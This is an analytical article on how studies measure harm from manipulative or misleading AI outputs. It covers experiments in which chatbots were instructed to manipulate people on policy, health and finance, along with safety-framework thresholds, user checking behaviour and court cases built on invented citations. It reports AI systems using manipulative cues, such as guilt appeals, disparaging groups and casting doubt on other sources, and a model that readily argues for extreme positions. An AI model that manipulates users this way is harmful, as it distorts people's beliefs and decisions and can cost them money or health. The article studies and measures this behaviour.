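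The researchers also looked at individual cues. Beliefs changed less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the AI disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was associated with what people did.

The researchers didn't randomly assign the cues, so the results don't show that guilt makes people harder to persuade. The AI may have appealed to guilt because someone kept disagreeing. An experiment could settle this by telling some AIs to use only guilt and others to avoid it.

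The cue counts are less reliable for borderline cases. The language model that searched for cues was right on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on 57% of a harder set. In a small comparison, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance. These errors probably can't explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, but they make the results for individual cues less certain.

People who talked to the AIs didn't seem to notice much difference either. In the policy experiments, they rated the AI told to manipulate 3.5 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective perspective, and the other AI 3.7. Both ratings are above the midpoint, although both AIs had instructions to argue for one side.

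### Cards that were hard to beat

When given only a goal, the AI strengthened fewer health beliefs through conversation than the static cards did (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93), although it was one of the most capable models of its time.

One reason is that the health cards were unusually effective, strengthening belief in 58% of people, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the format helped, because the health cards resembled reviews from ordinary users. One described a sleeping tablet that left the reviewer "out cold in 15 minutes". The finance cards summarised the views of investment analysts.

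The choice of cards affects how dangerous the AI seems. By odds ratio against the cards, the AI told to manipulate was least effective at strengthening beliefs in health (1.04) and most effective in finance (4.76). But the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was highest in health (59%) and lowest in finance (49%). Comparing the health result with the finance cards would give an odds ratio of about 7. That comparison would be unfair because the tasks differ, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the cards.

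Only a fourth group, given just a neutral description, would have shown the AI's full effect.

People also rated the health chatbots worse. The one given only a goal scored 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 for its finance counterpart, and people found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions when discussing health. The supplements were also invented, so the model could not have known anything else about them. A chatbot promoting a real drug could draw on real studies and patients' stories, or distort them, and might be considerably more persuasive.

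### What people risked

A choice involving money sounds closer to harm than a slider rating, but some of these choices are hard to interpret.

The petition measure partly repeats the belief measure. The researchers showed each person a petition that matched their final belief, and counted signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had argued for, so changing someone's mind also changed which petition they saw. In the earlier petition experiments, people's answers didn't affect which side their petition took.

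The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, assuming that nobody who began on the AI's side left it. About 77% of people who talked to the AI told to manipulate ended on its side, while 69% of those who read the cards ended on the cards' side. Of that 69%, 49% signed. If people on the AI's side had signed at the same rate, the share of the whole group who signed would have risen from 34% to 38%. It actually rose to 40%. Changed beliefs could therefore account for about three-fifths of the increase, even if the AI made nobody readier to act on their beliefs.

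In finance and health, asking for an adviser counts as a sign of influence. But a careful person might also consult a professional to check what a chatbot has said, so a safeguard that persuaded people to get a second opinion would look harmful on this measure.

Investing the £1 bonus was not clearly a bad decision either. The researchers told participants that the bonus would double if their chosen investments gained more than 5%, halve if they lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. The steady fund offered in the UK and the US gained about 8% in a good year and lost about 2% in a bad one, according to its description, so someone who put everything in that fund could expect to double the bonus in a good year and lose nothing in a bad one. The risky fund was still a favourable bet unless a bad result was more than twice as likely as a good one.

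The measure also appears to count anyone who invested, whichever fund they preferred. A participant who rejected the AI's case for the risky fund and confidently invested her bonus in the steady one would count as evidence of the AI's influence.

The funds, supplements and non-profit organisations were all fictitious, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. This protected people from real losses and stopped them discovering the deception, but it also prevented checks that some people would make outside the experiment, such as searching for a charity before donating. Researchers can use real causes when the request itself is harmless. In their charity experiment, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues asked for real donations to Save the Children.

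### Belief and action in three countries

People in India were more likely than people in the UK or the US to make both kinds of commitment on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less. They would have ranked as the least affected in a study that measured only belief, but as the most affected in one that measured only actions.

However, Akbulut and colleagues pooled the card and AI groups when they compared countries. If people in India were more willing to sign a petition both after reading cards and after talking to an AI, the difference between countries would be weak evidence about AI. Researchers would have to compare the AI's advantage over the cards in each country to find out whether it influences people more in one than another. The paper's warning that results from one country may not apply elsewhere is still sensible, especially since the policies and the funds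 also differed.

### The threshold in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but sets a much higher threshold than a change of belief. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

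| Part of the threshold | Closest measure in the test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Share of replies with a cue | Calm falsehoods and selective facts |
| Less able to make an informed decision | None | A test of what people understood before choosing |
| Decision not otherwise made | Extra commitments compared with the cards | A group that saw no slanted material |
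| Significant harm | None | Any real loss, or an estimate of one |

A belief flip alone wouldn't meet the threshold, because the law requires a decision. A manipulative reply that nobody acts on wouldn't ordinarily be enough to show that the threshold had been met either, although a system's aim can matter as well as its effect. Process harm, as Akbulut and colleagues use the term, can therefore occur without breaking this rule.

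Experiments are best suited to showing that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, but only for groups, not individuals. In finance, 62% of people invested their bonus after talking to the AI told to manipulate, compared with 52% after reading the cards. So the AI led at least 10 in every 100 people to invest when they would not have done so with the cards. For any one investor in the AI group, the chance that the AI made the difference is at least 10/62, or about 16%. It could be as high as 77%, because the AI may have put some people off investing while persuading others. A regulator investigating a single complaint would need more evidence, such as the conversation itself and what the person had planned beforehand.

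Experiments can't ethically cause significant harm, but the law also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and experiments could provide part of the evidence for that. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 more in every 100 users choose a savings product, and a typical buyer loses £3,000 on it, according to official records. The expected loss is £300 per user, but each person who bought because of the chatbot loses about £3,000. Whether that harm is significant is a legal judgment, which should be based on the £3,000 loss rather than the average across all users.

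### How Google defines the danger

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's plan for managing severe risks from its models, sets a different threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially".

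This definition requires changes in both belief and behaviour, so measuring only one is not enough. It also concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, whereas the EU ban concerns the marketing and use of an actual system. A model could therefore stay below Google's threshold while someone used it to defraud one pensioner, or exceed it before anyone had used the model illegally.

Google DeepMind's choice of measure mattered in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. The new model's conduct was worse than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in that it used manipulative cues more often, but it was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. The framework focuses on outcome harm, so the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

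A result of "not significantly better" is also weaker evidence in a study of this size. The policy comparison between the two AIs in the later experiments involved about 2,400 people and still could not rule out a difference of nearly 10 points in flipped beliefs. With 610 people, a new model could be noticeably more persuasive than the old one without the test detecting it. A developer that wants to show a model is no more dangerous needs to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then recruit enough people to rule it out.

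A test of conduct alone gave less reassuring results for the same model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade. This doesn't contradict the company's verdict, since being willing to argue for something is different from persuading people of it. But a model that refuses can't persuade anyone, and refusals are easier for the developer to measure than changes of mind, and probably easier to improve.

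Severe harm also depends on how many people a system reaches, which none of these tests measures. If manipulation leads 10 more users in every 100 to make a bad investment, it affects 100 people out of 1,000 users and a million out of 10 million. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. One possible reason is Simon's point that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The harm could also be hard to see, because someone who loses savings after a private conversation may never learn that the chatbot had a goal.

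## Uncertainty displays and source links: whether people check

Most chatbot users can look things up, unlike the people in Google DeepMind's manipulation test, and some developers encourage this by linking to sources or showing how uncertain an answer is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty. One made people agree with the AI more, another made them check less, and none reliably changed how often they were right.

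The 192 participants were US adults, most of them graduates and none with a medical job. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions after reading an answer that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. One wrongly stated that US regulators have approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Before deciding, participants could open links below the answer or use a Google search panel next to it.

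The researchers randomly split participants into four groups of 48. A control group saw the plain answer, and the others saw the same text with one of these displays:

- **Whole answer:** a single percentage, the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
- **Each step:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Each word:** red shading, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability. (A model can be unsure whether to write "common" or "frequent" without being unsure of the fact.)

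A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73%† |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09† | 3.96† | 4.16 |
| Clicked a link | 56% | No detectable change | 32%† | No detectable change |
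| Searched the web | 34% | No detectable change | 25%† | No detectable change |
| Accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

A researcher would reject the word display if they measured agreement, but the step display if they measured checking. None of the three displays appeared to improve accuracy. Confidence is harder to interpret. People were right about 65% of the time but rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5, so a little less confidence was probably an improvement. The step display did best on that measure.

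The word display raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the display would have seemed helpful with an AI that was right more than half the time.

The step display is more puzzling because people checked less but accepted no more wrong answers. Perhaps the checks they skipped would have found few errors, or the diagram helped them spot errors without checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for looking things up. Similarly, one woman interviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) took a high confidence rating to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

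With the step display, people also focused their remaining checks more on wrong answers. They searched the web for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while the control group showed no detectable difference between the two. The figures for link clicks are less reliable because the paper gives 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average out to the overall 32%. The three displays also differed in format and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so we can't attribute the results to the level of detail alone.

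### Saying, checking and finding

Surveys suggest that nearly everyone checks AI answers at least sometimes. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they sometimes, but not always, verified its answers. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said never. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verified. People's actual habits are unlikely to differ that much between the two studies, so the wording of the question and the choice of participants probably explain much of the gap.

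Stated intentions can still show what discourages people from checking. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, asked 1,417 people in Germany about AI answers to political questions. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People who already doubted an answer were more likely to want to check it. A link to a respected source may therefore reassure people so much that they don't open it.

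Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a system whose references scored poorly for accuracy.

Even an observed click rate can be ambiguous. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if people clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which may be enough. If they clicked on any references in 12% of answers, they left about seven out of eight answers unchecked.

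Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while they answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. About 28% of participants opened no other page. Not counting visits to AI tools, 82 people visited a website for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

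Participants knew that the extension was recording them, which may have made them check more than usual. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have avoided the tracking by using another browser window.

Visiting more websites was not associated with greater accuracy. One reason is that the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer is 2009, in France, but the chatbot gave 2000, in Estonia, as some sources do. Someone who checked could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Checking would probably work better on questions with a clear answer online.

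People who consulted more AI tools scored higher, but they did no better on questions where they used the tools more than usual. Their higher scores may therefore reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the tools.

### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of a warm tone. Half the participants got neutral answers, and the rest got the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Warmth had no detectable effect on checking or accuracy, but it roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, after allowing for factors such as trust and familiarity with the topic.

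When each question has four options, accuracy can fail to reflect part of a rise in agreement, as it did with the misled medical students. A researcher who recorded only whether people checked would also have concluded that warmth was harmless.

The paper emphasises that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect on agreement when it was right was almost as large (1.9 times the odds) and only just missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth may make people agree more whether or not the answer is true.

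### Buttons for checking

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI health assistant gave false information to all 477 participants. One false claim, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could click one if they wanted to. The rest had no verification option.

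Nearly half of people verified the information when they had the option. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked, and that the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it. If half the people offered a button click it, and their trust falls by 20 points while nobody else's changes, the average fall is 10 points. A safeguard can therefore look weak because few people use it, even if it works well for those who do.

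The people who chose to click may also have been more sceptical to begin with, as the German results suggest. The required button is a fairer test because those participants had no choice. Even so, all the information was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button would have made people distrust true information too.

Testing both true and false claims avoids this problem. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments in which a chatbot's claims about data came with citations to the analysis behind them. The citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims seem less accurate in the other. A citation that leads straight to the evidence for a claim may be more useful than a link to a long web page. However, accuracy ratings don't show what people would then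 do.

### What conversation logs record

Chat logs let researchers study real use without recruiting people for an experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs, each containing an AI answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to.

A language model sorted the users' messages into three categories. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. About a quarter of the pairs did not qualify, for example because the answer made no checkable claim. People checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs.

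Logs are useful for finding where people question answers. In the most heavily questioned tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, people questioned at least 70% of the answers. This resembles the split between people who always visited other websites and people who never did, but it may not reflect differences between people. The same user might question every answer about a software fault and none about the wording of an email. Heavily questioned conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). People checked only slightly more when the AI's answer expressed uncertainty.

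The logs don't record clicks on sources or anything people did outside the chat. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a dose and checks the answer in a reference book. If the dose is right and she asks her next question, the log shows her accepting the answer. If it is wrong and she tells the chatbot, the log shows her challenging it. If it is wrong and she closes the chat, the answer is left out of the analysis, which only includes answers that the user replied to. The last answer in every conversation is missing for the same reason, and it may be the one the person acts on.

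Some of the logged behavior counted as checking also falls short of verification. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same chatbot, not from an independent source. The true rate of verification could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from the rate whether people questioned the wrong ones.

### Errors caught

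For checking to correct a wrong answer, the person must check it, find the error and change their mind:

errors caught = P(check) × P(the check exposes the error) × P(the person revises)

All three probabilities apply to wrong answers only, and the second and third assume that the previous step has happened. Their product is the share of wrong answers that checking corrects.

Suppose staff at a company check 20% of their chatbot's wrong answers by reading the source. Half of these checks expose the error, and staff then revise their answer 80% of the time, so checking corrects 8% of the errors. The company adds a reminder, and the checking rate doubles. But the extra checks are quick glances to see that the source exists, and only 5% of them expose the error, so the share of all checks that expose an error falls from 50% to 27.5%.

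| Version | Checked | Check exposes the error | Person revises | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8.0% |
| With a reminder | 40% | 27.5% | 80% | 8.8% |
| With links to the exact passage | 20% | 75% | 80% | 12.0% |

The better links help people catch 50% more errors than the original version, even though people check no more often. The reminder greatly increases how often people check but helps them catch only eight more errors in every thousand.

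People who check often still fail to catch the error. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. One participant in the medical experiment reported carefully verifying answers through web searches and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right.

The third step may explain how warmth can increase agreement without reducing checking. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that when people find conflicting sources, a friendly tone makes them more likely to accept the chatbot's answer.

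The formula also leaves out the harm that checking can do. Someone may check a right answer, find a page that contradicts it and change their mind. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. With the reminder, checking corrects about four of the 50. If checking also leads people to reject 0.5% of the 950 right answers, they lose about five, and end up with slightly fewer right answers than if nobody had checked.

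### When checking is worth the trouble

Low rates of checking look alarming because a single unchecked answer can do serious harm. Biswas and Lin mention the American case of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI had invented. Looking up the decisions would have been far less trouble for the lawyers than being sanctioned.

But checking takes time, and most answers may be right. It pays to check an answer if:

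(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the AI's accuracy, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check catches 40% of errors and checking takes £1 worth of time, then checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than £50. By that standard, it makes sense to check a chatbot's advice on a tenancy agreement but not its pancake recipe.

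*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checks that take more effort as they become more thorough, from spotting obvious errors to redoing the work or consulting an expert. A quick look may be worthwhile even when a thorough check isn't.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), another theoretical paper, implies that people should spend less time checking as AI improves. Suppose each minute of checking catches half of the remaining errors. Someone who spends two minutes on each answer from an AI with an 8% error rate lets 2% through. If the error rate falls to 4%, one minute of checking still lets 2% through. In this model, if two minutes was the best amount of checking before, one minute is best now. The better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, and once its error rate reaches 2%, the person should stop checking.

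By the same arithmetic, someone who wrongly believes that the 8% AI has a 2% error rate won't check at all, so they will finish sooner but let four times as many errors through. A researcher who measured only time saved would count this as a benefit. They would also see a benefit from the video assistant whose users finished faster while it gave them false answers.

Not checking is defensible only if people know roughly how often the AI is wrong, and on which questions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, people said they checked more when the stakes were high, when they couldn't judge the answer themselves or when it seemed strange. The first two reasons are sensible, but checking answers because they seem strange will miss many misleading ones, which sound plausible. Yazan and colleagues recorded participants' browsing and found that people did not check wrong answers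 more often than right ones.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know and rely on AI more when its answers are harder to check. This extra reliance can be rational, but being hard to check doesn't make an answer more likely to be true.

People may also ignore losses that fall on others, as when a doctor saves time by passing on an unchecked answer and the patient bears the risk. Someone who never checks may not notice that the AI has become less reliable or that it is weak on a new subject. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), on AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, argues that as errors become rarer, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping users' trust accurate. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when no single check seems to be.

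Experiments are a poor guide to whether people check the right amount. The AI in them is often wrong half the time, which makes checking far more valuable than with a reliable assistant, but participants lose very little by being wrong. Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of 10p per correct answer. If a check had a 40% chance of correcting an error, it was worth 2p on average, which participants earned in about six seconds at the study's hourly rate. Yet 72% of participants opened at least one other page, so they checked more than the money justified. They might check even more if their health depended on the answer, or less if nobody was recording them.

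Two people who each check one answer in ten can run very different risks, depending on which answers they check. Someone who looks up the dose of a medicine but trusts the chatbot's pancake recipe is safer than someone who checks the recipe but trusts the dose.

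## Two safeguards compared under several measures

Few experiments on AI advice record whether people check it. In their April 2026 review of 22 such experiments, Raees and Papangelis list the measures that researchers used, and neither checking nor persistence is among them. These are some of the measures they do list:

| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
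| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 8 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong first answer after getting right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer after getting wrong advice. For the woman who answered twenty questions, both are 3/5, or 60%.

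The table probably makes over-reliance look more widely used as a measure than it is, because the reviewers left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Only two of the 22 studies reported both over-reliance and relative AI reliance, so results are hard to compare between studies that used different measures. The review also sorts safeguards by whether they helped. For example, it lists second opinions as helpful and showing the AI's uncertainty as making no difference. But how a safeguard is classified may depend on which measure each study used.

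Raees and Papangelis recommend standard definitions, equal attention to over-reliance and under-reliance, and tests with people who know the subject (20 of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other novices). They also want researchers to track people's reliance over time and check whether those people lose skills.

Ibrahim and colleagues go further and want researchers to measure how much of an answer people adopt, since someone may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation. They would also track clicks on sources and judge advice by what happens to the user, which may mean waiting days or weeks. They propose defining over-reliance as relying on the AI and not getting the outcome you wanted. That works for advice that can't be checked against a correct answer, but it doesn't separate bad advice from bad luck. It would count someone as over-reliant if they followed sensible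 investment advice and lost money, but not if they followed terrible advice and got lucky.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 misleading. Its developer tests two safeguards: a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, and a relevant excerpt from a source shown beside each answer. All the figures here are made up.

Without a safeguard, people accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the misleading ones. With the warning they accept 75% and 45%, and with the excerpt 90% and 50%. People who reject an answer look elsewhere and end up right 40% of the time. A month later, people still hold 50% of their false beliefs if they had no safeguard or saw the warning, and 30% if they saw the excerpt.

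| Measure | No safeguard | Warning | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers accepted | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| Task accuracy | 78.4% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| False beliefs left after a month | 60 | 45 | 30 |

The warning does best on the first measure and worse than the excerpt on all the others. On accuracy, it does worse than no safeguard. With the warning, people accept 600 right answers and reject 310 answers, some right and some wrong. They end up right on 40% of those 310, or 124, for a total of 724 out of 1,000.

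The warning lowers accuracy because it reduces acceptance of right and misleading answers alike by 15 percentage points. When people reject an answer, they rely on their own judgment, which is right 40% of the time, so the warning would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less often than people are. The excerpt instead makes people more selective about which answers they accept.

The last row depends heavily on the assumption about fading. If people who saw the excerpt also kept half their false beliefs, 50 would remain after a month, and the warning would do better. The excerpt does better only if people who saw it keep fewer than 45% of their false beliefs.

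The warning is sometimes the better choice, even though people end up with 276 wrong answers with it and 208 with the excerpt. With the warning, the AI misleads them 10 fewer times, but they make 78 more mistakes after rejecting an answer. The warning is therefore better if being misled does more than 7.8 times as much harm as a mistake made after rejecting an answer. That could be true of an app that identifies wild mushrooms, because someone who wrongly believes the app may be poisoned, while someone who distrusts it will usually leave the mushroom alone.

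Real safeguards may have much weaker effects than these. In the experiment with false health claims, for example, a warning icon alone did not lower trust.

### Estimating the harm itself

A formula can combine the steps from a misleading answer to a loss:

expected harm = people exposed × P(believed) × P(still believed at the decision) × P(acted on) × loss

Each probability applies only to people who have reached that step, and the loss is the average among those who act.

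Suppose each of the 200 misleading answers reaches a different person. Of the people who still believe the answer when they have to decide, one in five acts on it and loses £500. The expected loss is then £100 per person who still believes it.

| Time of decision | No safeguard | Warning | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | £12,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| A month later | £6,000 | £4,500 | £3,000 |

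The warning prevents more harm than the excerpt when people decide the same day, but less when they decide later. However, the formula leaves out the right answers that people reject, and people reject 120 more of them with the warning than with the excerpt. For same-day decisions, the warning's £1,000 advantage disappears if rejecting a right answer costs people more than about £8 on average.

The formula is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating a total. If the estimates of the three probabilities and the loss could each be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16. In a comparison, some of those errors cancel. For example, the excerpt leaves a third less harm than the warning after a month whether the people who act lose £500 or £5,000, as long as the safeguards don't affect who acts or how much they lose.

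The formula fails when people act without changing their beliefs, as many supporters in the petition experiments probably did. If a misleading answer affects only what people do and not what they believe, P(believed) is zero, and the formula gives zero harm. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the three probabilities with one measured quantity: the share of people who take the harmful action minus the share who do so in a control group.

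Unequal losses cause a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people read that a herbal remedy is safe. It is safe for 990 of them, but the other 10 have a liver condition, and taking it would cost each of them £50,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The average loss from taking it is £500 per reader. If 10% of all readers take the remedy, the formula gives an expected harm of £50,000.

That is correct only if the 10 vulnerable people are as likely to take the remedy as everyone else. If their doctors have warned them and only 1% take it, the expected harm is £5,000. If they are desperate for a cure and 40% take it, the expected harm is £200,000. The overall share of readers who take the remedy would barely change in either case. It is safer to calculate the harm separately for each group and add up the results, but an experiment with a few hundred healthy volunteers can't show what share of vulnerable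 people would take the remedy.

### Court filings with invented citations

Records of real events can supply some of what experiments lack. A lawyer who files a brief citing a case that an AI invented has acted on a misleading output, and the consequences are often on public record. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, tracks decisions around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed.

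The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of these, 462 were from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published a month earlier, instead describes the number of cases as still growing and cites a public tracker's total of 2,203. But a running total would keep growing even if courts found only one new case a year.

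The decline is also uncertain, because some decisions are added to the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions in late December 2025. It now holds 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin probably added more than 200 older decisions after that report. If another 86 decisions from the third quarter were added, that quarter would match the first quarter's current count.

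### What a count can show without a denominator

A count like this proves that the harm happens and gives a rough minimum for how often. Calculating the risk of using AI for a court filing would also require the total number of filings that people wrote with AI.

Nobody knows how many court filings were written with AI. The software company Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares some 955 documented US cases involving AI hallucinations with about 40 million US cases filed since 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* mentions another possible denominator, the 633,000 federal civil cases pending in 2025. This would give a rate of about one in 660, although it leaves out state courts, where some of the documented cases arose. The rates differ by a factor of more than 60, and both denominators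 include filings written without AI.

Estimating how many filings involved AI is difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But it also reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

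Recorded cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI-assisted filings doubled over that period, the risk per filing fell by about 60%, but if filings also fell by 19%, the risk didn't change. Recorded cases could also have fallen because judges stopped remarking on fake citations or because the errors became harder to spot.

Comparisons between groups also need denominators. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of the UK entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lawyers may have filed fewer documents written with AI, so these percentages don't show that lawyers are more careful. Lee gives a similar caution and notes that the entries include suspected and disputed cases.

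The records also omit what may be the worst outcomes. If an invented precedent persuades a judge and nobody notices, someone may lose a lawsuit they should have won, and no database will include it. But a recorded incident doesn't always mean a lost lawsuit. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. It also describes a New York judge's warning that fake citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. A study of only the AI's users would not measure those losses, because they fall on people the AI never misled.

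The AI's error rate can't replace the missing denominator. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, released up to late 2025, on 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document. If a model goes from 10 citations per document with a 4% error rate to 20 with a 3% error rate, the average document contains 0.6 false citations instead of 0.4, even though each citation is more reliable.

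Scientific papers are easier to audit, because researchers can examine the papers without fake references as well as those with them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. (Dividing one figure by the other would understate the rate for 2025, because the 111 million references also come from other years.)

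Even with a denominator, a rate can be wrong if the detection method is unreliable. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. When the researchers checked the source files, they found a rate of about 0.14%. Most of the apparent fabrications were caused by how they had extracted and classified the references.

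Detection errors matter for safeguards as well. Liu and her co-authors tested AI systems that check citations automatically. The best, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the false citations, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pooled results, only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the test citations were false, far more than in most real filings, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of its flags in practice. Like the invented warning, the checker looks much better if you count only the errors it stops. Its false alarms may still be acceptable, because looking up a real case costs much less than a court hearing about a fake one.

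### Matching the measure to the purpose

No single measure suits everyone who needs to know how harmful misleading outputs are.

| Purpose | Main measure | Needed alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Misleading answers accepted per 100 questions | Right answers rejected |
| Testing an interface | Discernment, with the AI's answers held constant | Errors caught by checking |
| Setting a legal threshold | Harmful decisions beyond those in a control group | Loss to each person affected |
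| Estimating social harm | Expected harm, added up across groups | Number of people exposed, records of real losses |

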